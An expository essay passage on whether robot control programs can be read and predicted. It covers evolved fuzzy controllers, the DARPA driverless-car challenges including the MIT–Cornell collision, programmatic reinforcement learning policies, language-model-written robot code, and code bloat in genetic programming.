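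In simulation, each controller's score was the time before the robot hit a wall multiplied by the robot's final distance from the starting point. A robot that lasted 60 seconds and ended 5 metres away scored 300, while one that spun on the spot scored nothing. A second evolutionary search generated the test corridors, favouring those in which earlier controllers had performed poorly.

Another search tuned four numbers: the angle between the sensors, the weight given to past readings, a factor that scaled the distances going into the rules, and a factor that scaled the steering angle coming out. Hoffmann scaled all the distances by the same factor to avoid distorting the meaning of the words. Someone reading the rules still has to know that factor. If it is 2, a wall at 0.6 metres enters the rules as 1.2 metres, which is not "near" at all by the dock robot's definition.

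The three inputs about obstacles came from a neural network, which Hoffmann had trained on 4,000 examples of recent sonar readings and steering angles. He added it because his earlier controllers, which used only current readings, could not reliably detect dead ends. The rules for turning round in a dead end were therefore stated in words, but the network's weights determined whether the robot was in one.

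Hoffmann illustrated the result with one simulated run, in which the robot turned round in a dead end and followed a wall to the exit. He reported that controllers from his earlier experiments had performed identically in simulation and on the physical robot, but he gave no success rate for the new one. His work shows that a search can keep a large fuzzy controller to a manageable number of rules, but not whether a person could follow nearly 200 rules that override one another.

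## Hand-engineered driving software in the DARPA challenges

Hoffmann's robot had to follow a simulated corridor without hitting the walls. A few years later, DARPA asked for vehicles that could drive for hours without help, first across a desert and then in traffic. The successful teams combined maps, planners, hand-written rules, formulas from control engineering and some machine learning, rather than relying on any one control language. They expected reliability to come from separate modules, software that restarted crashed modules, routines for getting unstuck, and months of test driving.

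### Three contests

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Desert, 229 km | Desert, 212 km | Streets of a former air base, about 85 km |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | 12 km | Stanley, 6 h 53 min 58 s | Boss, 4 h 10 min 20 s |

The first two contests, the Grand Challenges, took place in the Mojave Desert and had a time limit of ten hours. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains the rules. Two hours before the 2005 start, DARPA gave each team the route as a list of 2,935 GPS points, with a speed limit and a permitted width for each stretch. Nobody could help a vehicle once the race began. The vehicles did not have to choose a route or handle traffic. When one caught up with another, officials paused the slower one, and the faster one drove around it as a stationary obstacle.

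The 2007 Urban Challenge was much closer to ordinary driving. The vehicles had to obey California's traffic rules on closed roads shared with each other and about 50 human-driven cars. Teams received a map of the roads a day ahead and lists of checkpoints on the day, and each vehicle chose its own route between them. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) report in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that 89 teams registered and that three of the six finishers needed no human intervention. Xconomy's *Despite Strong Showing, MIT Team Finishes Out of the Money* describes a jam of seven vehicles at a four-way intersection and a robot that drove into a house. A chase car followed every robot, and its driver could pause the robot by radio, so the results do not show how the robots would have done unsupervised.

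### How Stanley drove

Stanford's Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with about 30 software modules running in parallel on three computers. As in subsumption, each module worked at its own pace and no master program coordinated them. Otherwise the design was closer to sense-plan-act. Data flowed one way, from the sensors to maps, then to a planned path, and then to the steering, throttle and brakes. Stanley differed from the robots of the 1970s in speed, planning a new path ten times a second. Thrun and colleagues relate the design to Gat's three-layer architecture, but Stanley left out the slow planner at the top because DARPA supplied the route.

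Five laser range finders on the roof scanned the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and labelled each square as drivable, occupied or unknown. In the first version, a square was occupied if two nearby laser readings differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres. This version mislabelled 12.6 per cent of the drivable ground in the team's test data. An error of half a degree in the vehicle's estimated tilt shifts a point 20 metres away by about 17 centimetres, enough for the software to label flat ground as occupied.

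The team found that the error grew with the time between the two readings, because the tilt estimate drifted. They changed the test so that a height difference counted for less if the readings were further apart in time. A computer tuned the new test's several adjustable numbers using a person's driving. The strip that the person drove over counted as drivable, and strips on either side counted as obstacles, although much of that ground was also clear. The computer changed one number at a time and kept each change that improved the labels.

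On separate test data, the share of drivable ground that the software mislabelled fell from 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent. It still labelled about 22 per cent of the side strips as obstacles, so it had not simply stopped detecting them. The improvement came from a person's idea about the error and numbers learned from data. Elkan had found a similar combination in the tuned rules of fuzzy controllers.

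Another part of Stanley's software went on learning during the race. The lasers detected obstacles only up to about 22 metres away, which was far enough to drive safely at up to 40 kilometres an hour, but the team estimated that Stanley would have to reach 56. The software used a camera to extend the range. It learned the colours of a patch of ground that it had classified as drivable from the laser data, then looked for similar colours up to 70 metres ahead. It could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second.

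Colour is an unreliable guide to where a robot can drive, since grass beside a road may be drivable too. The team therefore used the camera to control Stanley's speed but not its steering. If the camera software found no clear corridor for the next 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 40 kilometres an hour and relied on the lasers, so a false alarm only delayed it. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost to Sandstorm, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University.

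### Speed, steering and self-repair

Three modules each recommended a speed, and Stanley drove at the lowest. The path planner's speed accounted for bends, swerves and DARPA's speed limits. The health monitor lowered the speed after certain faults, for example to 16 kilometres an hour when the GPS signal disappeared. The third module responded to slopes and rough ground.

On rough ground, shaking increases roughly in proportion to speed, and that module used this relationship to slow Stanley down. If Stanley shook 25 per cent more than the limit at 40 kilometres an hour, the module cut the speed to 32, then raised it gradually as the vehicle covered smoother ground. The module reacted only after the first bump, but ruts often come in groups, so Stanley crossed the next ones more slowly. The team set the shaking limit and the rate of recovery so that Stanley's speeds matched a human driver's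 on similar ground.

The steering formula involved no learning. At its core was:

steering angle = ψ + arctan(kx / u)

Here ψ is the direction of the planned path relative to the vehicle, x is the sideways distance from the path to the front wheels, u is the speed, and k sets how strongly the vehicle corrects its position. If Stanley is parallel to a straight path but half a metre off it, and k is 1 per second, the formula turns the wheels 14 degrees towards the path at 2 metres a second but only 3 degrees at 10. In a simplified model of the vehicle, a small error shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), so the half-metre error falls to about 2.5 centimetres after three seconds. The team had to add corrections for the real vehicle's delays and slipping tyres.

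People wrote Stanley's steering formula, its path planner's scoring, and the software that restarted failed modules or switched their hardware off and on again. But machine learning made a large difference to how Stanley interpreted its sensors, and in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*, Thrun described Stanley as relying "massively" on machine learning and probabilistic modelling.

These safeguards did not catch every fault. During the race, the laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds. The late readings had inaccurate time stamps, so the software put phantom obstacles on the map. Stanley swerved sharply four times, once onto a bank beside the road. The bank was drivable and the data soon recovered, so the fault only delayed Stanley, but it might have been worse on a mountain pass.

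### Test driving

Stanford's team tracked the average distance between catastrophic failures, meaning moments when the safety driver had to take over. In December 2004 it was about 1.6 kilometres. By July 2005 it was 32 kilometres, still far too short for a 212-kilometre race. If failures happen at random, a vehicle that averages one failure every 32 kilometres has about one chance in 700 of finishing.

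Before the qualifying round that autumn, Stanley drove 673 kilometres without a failure, including one run of 322 kilometres. This was good evidence of improvement but could not guarantee that it would finish the race. A vehicle that fails every 225 kilometres on average has a 5 per cent chance of driving 673 kilometres without a failure, and would finish the race only about 39 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the race is no harder than the test course. The team stopped changing the software well before the race, and left out the radar because the software connecting it to a computer had repeatedly caused trouble.

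The Boss team, led by Carnegie Mellon, tested on a larger scale. Boss drove more than 3,000 kilometres by itself in 16 months, half of that distance in the first three weeks of October 2007. The team wrote a playbook of over 250 situations, from an ordinary stop sign to a jammed intersection, and regularly repeated tests from it to check that changes had not broken anything. It also ran endurance tests of at least six hours or 96 kilometres. These runs exposed a 2-millimetre gash in a wire that could cut off the vehicle's electrical power.

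Urmson and colleagues recognized that a team can "teach to the test", producing a vehicle that passes familiar scenarios but fails in new ones. They added sessions in which other drivers behaved normally but without a script. They still considered verifying urban driving software an unsolved problem, because nobody knew how to prove that a vehicle's sensors and model of the world were correct. Researchers later formally analyzed Caltech's Alice, another vehicle in the 2007 qualifying round.

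### Choosing a route and obeying traffic rules

Boss was a Chevrolet Tahoe, and Stanford's entry for 2007, Junior, was a Volkswagen Passat. Both vehicles calculated the best route to the next checkpoint from every point on the road map, so a vehicle that missed a turn already had the best route from its new position.

Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008), in *Junior*, give the calculation as:

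V(x) = min over u of [c(x, u) + Σ p(y | x, u) V(y)]

V(x) is the expected cost of reaching the checkpoint from location x. For each action u, such as driving on or changing lanes, the planner adds the immediate cost c, which is mostly travel time, to the expected cost from the locations where the vehicle might end up. It weights the expected cost from each location y by the probability p of ending up there. If a lane change has a 10 per cent chance of success at each point, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance and thirty give 96 per cent. Junior therefore changed lanes early before a turn.

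Boss also planned around blocked roads that might reopen. When it found a blockage, it added a large penalty to that road, which then halved over each fixed period. For example, if the penalty starts at ten minutes and halves every five, and a detour takes two minutes longer than the blocked road, Boss will prefer the blocked road again after about 12 minutes and go back to check it.

A behaviour layer below the route planner applied the traffic rules. Boss's tracking software sometimes lost a car for a moment or split it into several objects, so the team didn't rely on it to remember which car had reached a four-way stop first. Instead, they drew a zone around each stop line and recorded when it became occupied. The zone that had been occupied longest had priority, regardless of how the tracker identified the car inside it.

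Before crossing moving traffic, Boss added up the time it needed to cross, the delay in its system and a safety margin. If these came to eight seconds, a car approaching at 10 metres a second had to be more than 80 metres away. The gap in traffic also had to stay open for a full second before Boss moved, in case the tracker had briefly lost a car.

Junior used a finite-state machine with 13 states, such as driving forward, waiting at a stop sign, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Unlike a T-R program, it responded to the same conditions differently depending on which state it was in. Someone who reads the states and transitions can easily work out what Junior might do next, but predicting when is harder because that depends on timers, distance thresholds and the output of the tracking software.

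Finally, a motion planner turned the chosen behaviour into a path. On roads, both vehicles simulated possible paths to the left and right of the lane's centre and chose the one that scored best for progress and clearance. In car parks, which have no lanes, they searched combinations of position and direction, including reversing.

### Getting unstuck

Boss's recovery routines handled planning failures without having to determine whether the road was blocked or the software's model of the road was wrong. If the vehicle had not moved 10 metres towards its goal in 90 seconds, or the motion planner reported a failure, the behaviour layer raised a number called the recovery level and chose a new goal. Higher levels allowed riskier manoeuvres.

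In an ordinary lane, the sequence was:

1. Try to reach a point 20 metres ahead, then 30, then 40.
2. Back up 10 metres, which gives the sensors a different view of the obstacle.
3. Try the points ahead again, with small changes.
4. Mark the road as blocked and make a U-turn. On a one-way road, look for a path outside the lane.

If Boss got stuck again soon after a recovery, it resumed the recovery process at a higher level instead of starting over. A separate routine chose a random nearby goal if the vehicle had moved less than a metre in five minutes.

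Boss needed these routines in the race. Once, when a car ahead of it at a stop line drove off, a bug prevented the motion planner from updating that car's position, so every attempt to plan a path forward failed. The recovery routine eventually chose a U-turn, and Boss drove an extra 2.7 kilometres and carried on with the bug still in its program. Without that routine, it would probably have stayed at the stop line until an official intervened. Urmson and colleagues call the recovery system a key element of winning, and *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009) also attributes part of Boss's success to its handling of "abnormal situations and system glitches".

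The routines also made the program more complex and introduced bugs. In the qualifying round, one bug placed a recovery goal about 30 metres behind Boss, and the vehicle began backing up before DARPA paused it. Urmson and colleagues estimated that Boss would have saved about 15 minutes in the final by asking a person for help three times, and they recommended this approach for future vehicles.

Junior had a similar sequence. It could cross the centre line, turn round, temporarily erase its map of a car park or skip an unreachable checkpoint. As a last resort, it looked for any path to a nearby GPS point, regardless of traffic rules. But the race hardly tested these measures, because officials repeatedly paused Junior when it faced a traffic jam. Montemerlo and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether it would have acted sensibly in a prolonged jam.

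### The MIT–Cornell collision

About four and a half hours into the 2007 race, MIT's Talos ran into trouble with Cornell's Skynet at a sharp turn beside concrete barriers. Three days later, MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge Plays by Different Rules* (2007) reported that officials had not determined which team was at fault. The two teams then compared their vehicles' recorded data. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, reconstructed these events:

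1. Skynet's software outlined the lane by drawing straight lines between GPS points. At the sharp turn, the barriers took up much of this outline. Small measurement errors were enough to leave the planner with no permitted path, so Skynet kept braking.
2. The tracking software matched some sensor readings to the wrong object and created a phantom obstacle for about two seconds. The planner declared the lane blocked, and the recovery routine made Skynet reverse.
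3. Talos came up behind the chase car that was following Skynet. It should have queued, but a bug had made the lane on its map 3 metres too wide. It drove past the chase car to the stop line.
4. Skynet moved forward, and its planner again found no path. The recovery routine removed the lane limits, but this did not help. A rule against reversing twice, which was there to prevent an endless loop, left Skynet waiting in the intersection.
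5. Talos's software found no traffic approaching from the left and planned a path around Skynet. It classified anything slower than 3 metres a second as a fixed object, so it did not reserve any space in front of Skynet.
6. A slight change in the sensor readings gave Skynet's planner a path, and Skynet set off at about 1.5 metres a second. The planner disregarded Talos, which was outside the lane outline and not yet in the way.
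7. Talos turned right, across the front of Skynet, to line up with its lane. It lost its last safe path about half a second before the impact and could not stop in time.

The damage was minor, and both vehicles finished the race.

Most of these rules had a sensible purpose. As Talos moved, its lasers detected different parts of a wall through a gap, and the tracking software could misclassify the change as a moving car. The 3-metre threshold prevented many of these errors. MIT had earlier tried to identify vehicles by their size and position, but the software lost a car at an intersection, gave it a new number when it reappeared, and sent Talos out of turn. The new method fixed that problem but left Talos unable to anticipate a slow vehicle's movements.

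The crash also shows a drawback of recovery routines. Skynet's routine let it respond to a blockage without human help, but the blockage was not real, and the response put Skynet in a position neither team had prepared for. A human driver who had just seen a car reverse in an intersection would have expected it to move again.

The teams could explain what happened because they had good records. They could replay the sensor data, find the rule behind each action and distinguish a bug, such as the widened lane, from a difficult compromise, such as the speed threshold. But neither team could have found the whole sequence in its own code before the race, because half of it was in the other team's code. The sequence also depended on the shape of one turn and on errors that lasted a few seconds.

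About 90 minutes earlier, Talos had collided with Caroline, a slow-moving German robot that Talos's software had also classified as a fixed object. The data from that collision contained a clue to the problem, but the race was still under way. Fletcher and colleagues later suggested relaxing the lane limits in an emergency, since avoiding another vehicle matters more than staying in lane.

### Whether anyone could understand the whole program

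The teams' articles do not give line counts for their code, but the number of people involved gives some idea of the scale. Cornell had 12 core members and 9 part-time contributors. The article on Boss has 42 authors from five organizations, who together covered sensors, tracking, maps, traffic rules and planning. One person could understand the overall design and perhaps a few modules in detail, but probably no one could keep every threshold and exception in mind.

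The vehicles recorded the data that passed between modules, so engineers could usually trace a decision afterwards, but they were less able to predict the effect of a change. After the qualifying round, Junior's team thought the vehicle was too cautious about merging and lowered its distance thresholds. In the race, Junior turned left in front of a robot travelling at 32 kilometres an hour, and an official paused the other robot. The team realized only afterwards that the new thresholds, though easy to read, were too low for faster traffic.

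The Boss team handled this problem by rerunning its tests after each change, which does not require anyone to understand the whole program. This approach worked well enough to win a race on closed roads with no pedestrians or traffic lights.

### From hand-written rules to learned driving

Stanley's designers used data to set the parameters in their terrain test and to train the camera software to recognize the road. Companies that build driverless cars have since used neural networks for many more tasks, starting with recognizing vehicles, people and lane markings. The networks now also predict what other road users will do, and in many systems they help choose the car's path. Some developers train a single network to produce a driving path from camera images.

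A network could learn from many examples that a car creeping through an intersection may speed up, so its designers would not need a cut-off like the one in Talos. But if the network misjudged such a car, engineers would have no threshold like the 3-metre one to find in the code. They could still record what the sensors detected and what their own car did, and repeat the situation in tests, as the DARPA teams did.

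## The present case for policies written as programs

People wrote most of the rules and thresholds in the DARPA vehicles. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wanted a computer to find the rules, but in a form people could still read. A simulated racing car learns from rewards, as it would with a neural network, but the finished policy has to be a program written in a small programming language.

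### The racing language

The policy takes in the history of what the car has sensed and done, and gives out the next action. At each step the car earns a reward r, which depends on its speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line. The value of a program e is

R(e) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over possible runs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The computer searches for the program with the highest R(e) among those that fit a "sketch", in which a person fixes the program's general shape and leaves the details open.

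The racing sketch assumes that a few PID controllers can drive the car. PID is the standard industrial controller with which Mamdani compared fuzzy rules, and here its term for accumulated error covers only the last five readings. In simplified form, the sketch is:

```
program    = controller, or: if condition then program else program
controller = c1 × error + c2 × sum of recent errors + c3 × latest change
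condition  = weighted sum of sensor readings > 0,
             or several of these joined by "and" or "or"
```

The computer chooses the numbers, the sensors and the branches. It first trains a neural network to race, then searches for a program whose actions are close to the network's.

After training on a track called Aalborg, the search produced this program for the accelerator, rewritten here for legibility:

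```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97 × (0.44 − RPM)
     + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of 0.44 − RPM)
     + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
else the same, with 0.40 in place of 0.44
```

TrackPos is the car's position across the track, with 0 at the centre line, and RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Roughly, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. It accelerates harder the further the engine is below its target, and eases off if the engine speed is rising. If the car is on the centre line and the engine has stayed at 0.40 for five readings, the command is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.16. If the engine has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term is −0.49 and outweighs the others.

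The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. The network it imitates has three layers of 600 units each and some smaller ones.

Anyone can work out a command from this text, but "on the centre line" is a strict condition. If −1 and 1 are the edges of a track 10 metres wide, the car has to be within 5 millimetres of the centre to meet it. A separate program steers towards the centre line, so the car might stay that close on a long straight, but a reader would have to watch a race to find out how often it does.

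### Lap times and crashes

Verma and colleagues trained a network and a program on each of two tracks, then tested each pair on two tracks it had not been trained on.

| Track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| CG Track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
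| Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The programs were 13 per cent slower than the networks on one training track and 45 per cent slower on the other, but they completed all four new tracks, where the networks crashed. The programs also steered more smoothly. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network.

In another test, Verma and colleagues made the two sensors that the programs rely on fail at random. When each sensor was blocked half the time on CG-Speedway-1, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21 metres.

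These differences are large, but they come from very few trained policies. The article gives no results for repeated training runs, and a network's performance can depend heavily on its random starting weights. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, lists this variability as one of the faults of neural policies. Rajabpour and colleagues later reran the races and found other explanations for much of the gap.

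### The claims and their support in 2018

Advocates say that programmatic policies generalize to new tracks and are easier to interpret. They also say that standard software can verify these programs, that people can edit them, and that designers can build their own knowledge into them.

Verma and colleagues did not test interpretability, which they considered hard to demonstrate by experiment. They called their programs "human-readable by construction", and the accelerator program supports this if "readable" means that a person can trace a single command. They didn't test editing either. A reader can see that changing 0.40 to 0.38 lowers the engine speed when the car is away from the centre line, whereas no single weight in the network has such a clear meaning. But the reader can't tell from the program how the change would affect the lap time.

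There is better evidence for verification. Verma and colleagues used automated tools to prove that if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A reader can check this by hand:

- The change in engine speed alters the first term by at most 3.97 × 0.006, or 0.02.
- It alters the last term by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or 0.29.
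- If the car moves on or off the centre line, the target jumps by 0.04, which alters the first term by another 0.16.
- The middle term changes by less than 0.01.

The total is below 0.49. Verma and colleagues knew of no verification tool for neural networks that could handle their racing network in a reasonable time. However, the proof covers only the accelerator command and doesn't guarantee that the car stays on the track.

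The programs also depended heavily on the designers' knowledge. In the 12 hours allowed, the search without the sketch found no program that could complete a lap. With a sketch that permitted only a single PID controller and no "if", it found one that lapped CG-Speedway-1 in 1:01.60, only 0.04 seconds slower than the full method. On that track, the choice of PID control mattered far more than the branches the computer added. In *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, Verma (2019) presents the use of such knowledge as an advantage, because methods for training networks lacked a comparable way to include it.

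A program written to imitate a neural network may perform much worse than the network. Verma, Le and colleagues call this the "distillation gap" in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their method reduces the gap by alternating between improving a policy with a neural network's help and fitting a program to the result.

### DiPRL and the return of ordered rules

The claims made for policies written as programs have changed little since then. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) write that programmatic policies let people interpret what a computer has learned, edit it and verify that it is correct. Their method trains a weighted blend of programs and penalizes uncertainty about which one to use, so that a single program has nearly all the weight by the end of training.

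A program in Hu and colleagues' language is either an action or "if B then A else E", where B is a condition, A is an action and E is another program. This amounts to an ordered list of conditions and actions in which the first true condition determines the action, as in a T-R program. Each condition tests whether a weighted sum of features is above zero, a type of condition Nilsson had proposed when he drew a T-R program as a neural network. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2005 paper on learning "teleoreactive logic programs" as an early example of policies written as programs. But their method does not require the regression property, so an action has to earn reward but need not bring about a condition higher in the list.

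One of their programs balances a pole on a moving cart:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6a − 2.3w > 0 then push left else push right
```

Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and a and w are the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right and everything else is zero, the sum is −0.49, so the program pushes the cart right, back under the pole. If the pole leans equally far to the left, the sum is 0.17 and the program pushes the cart left. This program gets the maximum score of 500. It is also simpler than most, since the programs from the three scored runs on this task averaged 4.7 levels deep.

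Hu and colleagues compared their programs with PPO networks. On a puzzle that involves fetching a key and opening a door, the programs scored 0.95 and the networks 0.97. The programs did somewhat worse at landing a spacecraft (260 against 283), but much better at making a simulated cheetah clear hurdles (724 against −780), a task on which ordinary PPO is known to struggle. These results, from three training runs per task, show that a program need not perform much worse than a network when the inputs are a few meaningful numbers.

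Hu and colleagues left it to future studies to test whether people understand the programs better. They also warn that people may trust a program too much because it is readable, even if nobody has tested its behaviour.

### Robot code from language models

Language models can now write much longer control programs. In *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software*, Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ten successful demonstrations of each of four kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer. The model wrote a program for each task and revised it based on its performance in simulation. The final programs, which run without the language model, succeeded in 64.2 per cent of test runs, up from 28.3 per cent for the first versions.

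A neural network trained on the same ten demonstrations succeeded in 9.2 per cent of runs, and GR00T N1.5, a large robot model trained on many tasks, succeeded in 62.5 per cent. However, the programs had better inputs. The simulator labelled each pixel with the object it belonged to, and the programs also received depth measurements and contact signals. In a smaller experiment, limiting the programs to camera images and the robot's own state cut their success rate from 65.0 to 22.5 per cent. With the same inputs as the networks, the programs would probably have succeeded less often than GR00T.

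Kuroki and colleagues also tested the approach on a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1, using code written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The robot closed a drawer in four of five trials, closed a refrigerator in three of five, and walked to a kitchen appliance or cabinet and stopped in four of five. A separate controller handled its balance and joint movements, and the team adjusted some settings for the physical objects.

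These programs are far longer than the racing program. The final versions for the four kitchen tasks contain a total of 741 "if" and "elif" (else-if) statements, up from 622 in the first versions. *Scheduling That Speaks* limits its programs to a depth of four because large ones are hard for people to understand. Engineers can search, test and edit long Python programs, but the argument that a person can understand a policy quickly doesn't apply to programs of this length.

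Other recent results are similar. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) tests whether robots act on the right object in the right place. Programs written by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 completed 51.4 per cent of tasks, and those written by OpenAI's GPT-6 completed 47.3 per cent. Both models' programs chose the wrong object in nearly a quarter of attempts. In *RegHarness* (2026), a code-writing system succeeded in 28 of 45 trials on a physical arm, compared with 21 for an earlier system. This difference could easily be due to chance.

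The language model's share of this success is uncertain. *CaP-X* (2026) points out that many earlier systems relied on high-level functions designed by people, which makes the model's contribution hard to measure. Brooks had made the same criticism of Koza's wall follower.

In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to fixing the program in advance, because a programmer, human or not, has to anticipate how the robot should respond to every unclear image or failed grasp. They instead had GPT-6 Astra control physical robot arms throughout each task, writing new code as needed. It succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials in seven of eight task set-ups. In one set-up, it turned six dice to show a chosen number in all ten trials, but took an average of 38 minutes and $21 of computing. A faster version took 17 minutes.

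Kuroki and colleagues found the opposite in their kitchen tasks, where the finished programs outperformed live control by the same model, 64.2 per cent to 51.7 per cent. The two results are compatible, because the live controller in the kitchen could make only a limited number of movements, whereas Jia and colleagues allowed up to two hours per trial. Live control seems to suit tasks in which the robot can stop while the model plans, which it cannot do while driving.

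### Who made the claims first

Assilian made an early case for readable controllers by using verbal rules to control a steam engine. Nilsson later called teleo-reactive programs "intuitive and easy to write", which describes the programmer's experience more than a later reader's. Brooks, who emphasized the robot's surroundings, came closest to denying that a readable program is predictable.

The claim about verification goes back to Rosenschein and Kaelbling's work on Flakey, and Brooks doubted it early on. Nilsson suggested a program that would use a model of each action's effects to check for the regression property, a more modest goal than a full proof.

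Brooks's layers and Assilian's unordered rules are less direct precedents for the claim about editing. Nilsson was more cautious, because he had found that errors left in a T-R program may cause no trouble until a larger program uses that program.

Assilian built an operator's knowledge into a controller, as designers do today with program sketches. Koza and Rice considered such built-in human knowledge a weakness in a rival system, and Harvey, Husbands and Cliff objected to high-level primitives for the same reason.

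Nilsson claimed that universal T-R programs generalize, while Ginsberg denied that prepared responses could ever be enough. Jia and colleagues now make much the same argument as Ginsberg against programs that language models write in advance.

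## Can a reader predict the robot from its program?

A patient reader can usually trace one command in a program, but predicting what the robot will do over a whole run is harder. The early literature contains arguments on both sides about whether reading the program is enough to make that prediction.

### Goals, surroundings and closed boxes

Nilsson claimed that T-R programs are intuitive to write. Their regression property, which makes each action lead towards the goal, also helps readers. Anyone who reads the bar-grabbing program can predict that the robot will end up holding the bar, wherever the bar is.

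The robot's route is much harder to predict than its goal. Nilsson acknowledged that a robot with several ways to reach its goal may seem to hop erratically between them, even though each successful action brings it closer. The prediction about the goal also depends on actions "usually" having their normal effects, and in a footnote he chose not to define "usually" more precisely. A reader can't tell from the program alone whether the robot will get a particular bar in a particular room.

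Brooks's principle that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment goes back to Herbert Simon, who pointed out that an ant's path across a beach is complicated because the beach is. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks added that the complexity may lie in an observer's description rather than in the robot's design.

A reader can't predict the robot's path from the program alone, because each action changes the sensor readings in a way that depends on the room, and the program doesn't describe the room. The three lines for the dock make the robot turn once and drive straight across an empty floor. If people keep moving the dock, the same lines make it follow a tangled path.

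The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg considered the opposite task of working out a mechanism from behaviour. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary machines with sensors wired to motors. In one, each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns left and charges at the lamp. People who watch such a machine are tempted to say that it hates the lamp.

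*Lab 4* (2007), a Swarthmore College class exercise, quotes the central passage of Braitenberg's book. Braitenberg argued that many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour, so nobody can determine the exact mechanism "without opening the box". He also thought that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. He concluded that inventing a machine is easier than explaining one, and called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention.

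Someone reading a program can already see the robot's internal mechanism, so Braitenberg's argument favours having the text. But he also remarked that his machines' behaviour often went beyond what he had planned, even though he knew every wire in them. That supports Brooks.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) later tested the uphill half by asking twelve language models to rebuild 75 hidden game-playing programs, also written by language models, from their behaviour. In each of five rounds, a model watched the hidden program play 20 games and could design up to five opponents to test its responses. The score was the share of the initial difference in actions that the rebuilt program eliminated.

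The best model, GPT-5, eliminated 72 per cent and the weakest 34 per cent. No model matched more than 7 of the 75 programs almost perfectly. Designing opponents helped only a little, even for the strong models. So the models could write such programs but could only partly recover them by watching, much as Braitenberg would have expected. The comparison slightly favours writing, though, because a model can write any good program, but here it had to match a particular one.

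### Branches that do nothing

Koza and Rice's 207-point program for pushing a box is hard to follow, because the search that produced it rewarded only the position of the box. Its language is small. IFSTK runs the first of its two branches if the robot is stuck, and the second otherwise. IFBMP does the same, but checks whether the robot has bumped into something. PROGN2 runs two branches in order and returns the value of the second. S00 to S11 are sonar readings. MF moves the robot forward, TL turns it left and TR turns it right.

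Some branches of evolved programs in this language have no effect. A nine-point example, invented for illustration, contains the two common kinds:

```
(IFSTK (PROGN2 S02 (TR))
       (IFSTK (TL)
              (IFBMP S07 (MF))))
```

If the robot is stuck, the program reads S02, throws the number away and turns right. S02 therefore has no effect, and neither does the PROGN2 that holds it. If the robot isn't stuck, the program reaches the second IFSTK, which repeats a test that has just failed. The robot has not moved in between, so the test fails again and TL never runs. Without the useless parts, five points remain:

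```
(IFSTK (TR) (IFBMP S07 (MF)))
```

The new version is easy to read. The robot turns right if it is stuck, does nothing if it is bumped, and otherwise drives. S07 only returns a number, but that number may decide what the robot does next if this expression sits inside a comparison. A reader therefore can't tell whether S07 matters without checking the code around it.

Motor commands cause more trouble because they can appear inside a test. In `(IFLTE (MF) S03 (TL) (TR))`, the robot drives forward to get the first number for the comparison, then turns. A test repeated after such a movement may give a different answer, so the reader can't delete the repeated test. Someone reading 207 points has to settle questions like these at branch after branch before starting to consider how the robot handles the box.

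### Why evolved programs grow

Researchers in genetic programming use the term "bloat" for programs getting longer without getting correspondingly better. They have proposed several causes, which can operate together.

One reason useless code spreads in evolved programs is that it protects them against crossover. Suppose two programs behave identically, but the first consists of 10 useful points and the second has 90 useless ones as well. A random cut always hits a useful point in the first program, but does so only a tenth of the time in the second. The longer program's offspring are therefore more likely to work as well as their parent, so its descendants spread even though the extra code does nothing for the robot.

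Programs also grow because harmless crossovers add more code than they remove, on average. Crossover can safely insert a branch of any size into a useless region, but it can safely remove a branch only if the branch lies entirely inside that region.

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli gave a more general explanation in 1997. Far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour. For example, `(IFSTK X X)` does the same as X, and this wrapping can be repeated again and again. Once better programs become hard to find, a search that keeps equally good ones tends towards longer programs because most of the candidates are long.

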